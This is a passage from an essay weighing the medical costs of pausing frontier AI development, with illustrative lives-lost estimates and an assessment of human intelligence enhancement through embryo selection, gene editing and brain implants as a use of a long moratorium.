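As of October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). That depends on what counts as AI discovery or design, since in September they approved a cancer drug from a company that combines machine learning with laboratory experiments.

AI might eventually help with trials too. Regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates, so companies could save a lot of time by predicting which trials will fail. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes a start-up that correctly predicted the results of five of six trials. That is promising, but six trials are too few to show the method is reliable.

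In an earlier essay, Amodei noted that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. At that speed, a drug that AI designed today would reach patients around 2034. Curing most major diseases within 5–10 years would therefore require much faster trials as well as better AI. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests and existing data in place of some control groups.

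Suppose Amodei's forecast is right. Suppose also that major diseases kill 40 million people a year and that the new cures would prevent half of those deaths. Each year's delay would then cost 20 million lives. If a pause lasts L years, and s is the share of medical progress that depends on new frontier models, the cost is:

lives lost = 20 million × L × s

| Length of pause | If all progress depends on new frontier models (s = 1) | If a quarter does (s = 0.25) |
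|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.3 million | 0.6 million |
| One year | 20 million | 5 million |
| Ten years | 200 million | 50 million |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that supporters of a moratorium can't dismiss the medical harm. With about 8 billion people alive today, a one-year pause that led to 20 million deaths would save more people than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by more than 2.5 points.

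Someone who shares Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% risk could easily think a pause would achieve that. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that extra time wouldn't reduce it, would see only the drawbacks.

The main reply is that a pause need not stop most medical AI. The draft treaty would let drug discovery work continue, and most specialised biological models fall below its limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, want a halt lasting decades. But a page on their book's website, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, allows for existing AIs to keep running on monitored chips.

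This reply holds for a short pause. Most drugs that could reach patients in the next few years are already in trials, which a halt to AI training wouldn't stop. Governments could also speed up approvals during the pause. Cutting a year from the approval process would make up for a one-year delay in designing a drug.

The reply is weaker for a long pause, because many of the cures Amodei hopes for probably need AI much better at science than today's models. The medical benefits lost each year are therefore likely to grow the longer a pause lasts. The reply also fails for the civil society coalition's proposal to halt the deployment and sale of frontier models, and for Buterin's 90–99% cut in computing power.

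### Could a halt give people time to become smarter?

Some advocates of a long halt want to use the time to raise human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the same institute, argue roughly that today's scientists may not be able to make superintelligence safe and that much smarter people would have a better chance. They would also trust smarter humans more than smarter machines.

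If the halt lasts for decades, there is a reasonable argument for hurrying biotechnology that could make researchers smarter. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that delaying AI could reduce the total danger to humanity even if other risky technologies continued. But safety researchers would eventually make less progress each year, while the risk of another disaster, such as one from self-replicating nanotechnology, kept accumulating. Smarter researchers could keep making progress for longer.

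Embryo selection is the most developed genetic method. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and reads their DNA. Software then gives each embryo a score based on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny statistical link to intelligence, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. The expected gain in IQ points, compared with choosing at random, is roughly:

gain = i × r × 15/√2

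Here i is how many standard deviations the best embryo's score typically lies above the average, and r is the correlation between the score and measured intelligence. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and dividing by √2 accounts for siblings being more alike than strangers.

With ten embryos, i is about 1.54. If the score explained 10% of the variation in intelligence, r would be 0.32 and the gain about 5 points. Because such scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, the real gain would probably be smaller, and even 5 points would barely change what one researcher could do.

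Gene editing could in theory achieve much more, but scientists would have to make many accurate changes to one embryo. They often don't know which variants affect intelligence and which merely tend to be inherited alongside those that do. A helpful variant might also increase the risk of a disease. Scientists have not shown that even a single edit is safe enough for reproduction, which is one reason professional groups want a ten-year halt.

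Both methods would take about a generation to have much effect. A child born in 2028 would be 25 in 2053. If the technology took another ten years to develop, the first children born using it would start work as researchers in about 2063. Amodei wrote this year that another year or two of scaling would probably produce the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even if that took ten years longer than he expects, a child born in 2028 would still be at school.

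The plan therefore needs a very long moratorium first. Over 25 years, better algorithms would probably make chip controls inadequate, so governments would also have to restrict AI research. If superintelligence is 50 years away, which Buterin considers possible, these children could contribute without a moratorium.

Buterin prefers connecting people more closely with AI, eventually through brain–computer interfaces. This could help people who are already adults, without the wait for children to grow up. But today's implants mainly help people with paralysis communicate or control devices, and nobody seems to have shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at research.

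The ethical objections to genetic enhancement are serious. The child can't consent, and wealthy families would probably benefit first. Ranking embryos by predicted intelligence could encourage contempt for people with intellectual disabilities, and government support for it would recall the eugenics programmes of the last century. Children might also feel pressure to work on the problem they were selected to help solve. Supporters reply that parents would choose freely and that the same techniques could prevent inherited diseases. Sandberg notes that people disagree about the values involved, which makes enhancement hard to assess.

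Enhancement does badly on the four questions. It protects nobody directly, and an enhanced researcher could use the same abilities to build more dangerous AI. It also takes a generation, because the children have to grow up first, and neither money nor AI can speed that up. Medical uses may justify reproductive genetics, but it is a poor reason for a moratorium because today's safety researchers could use the time much sooner.
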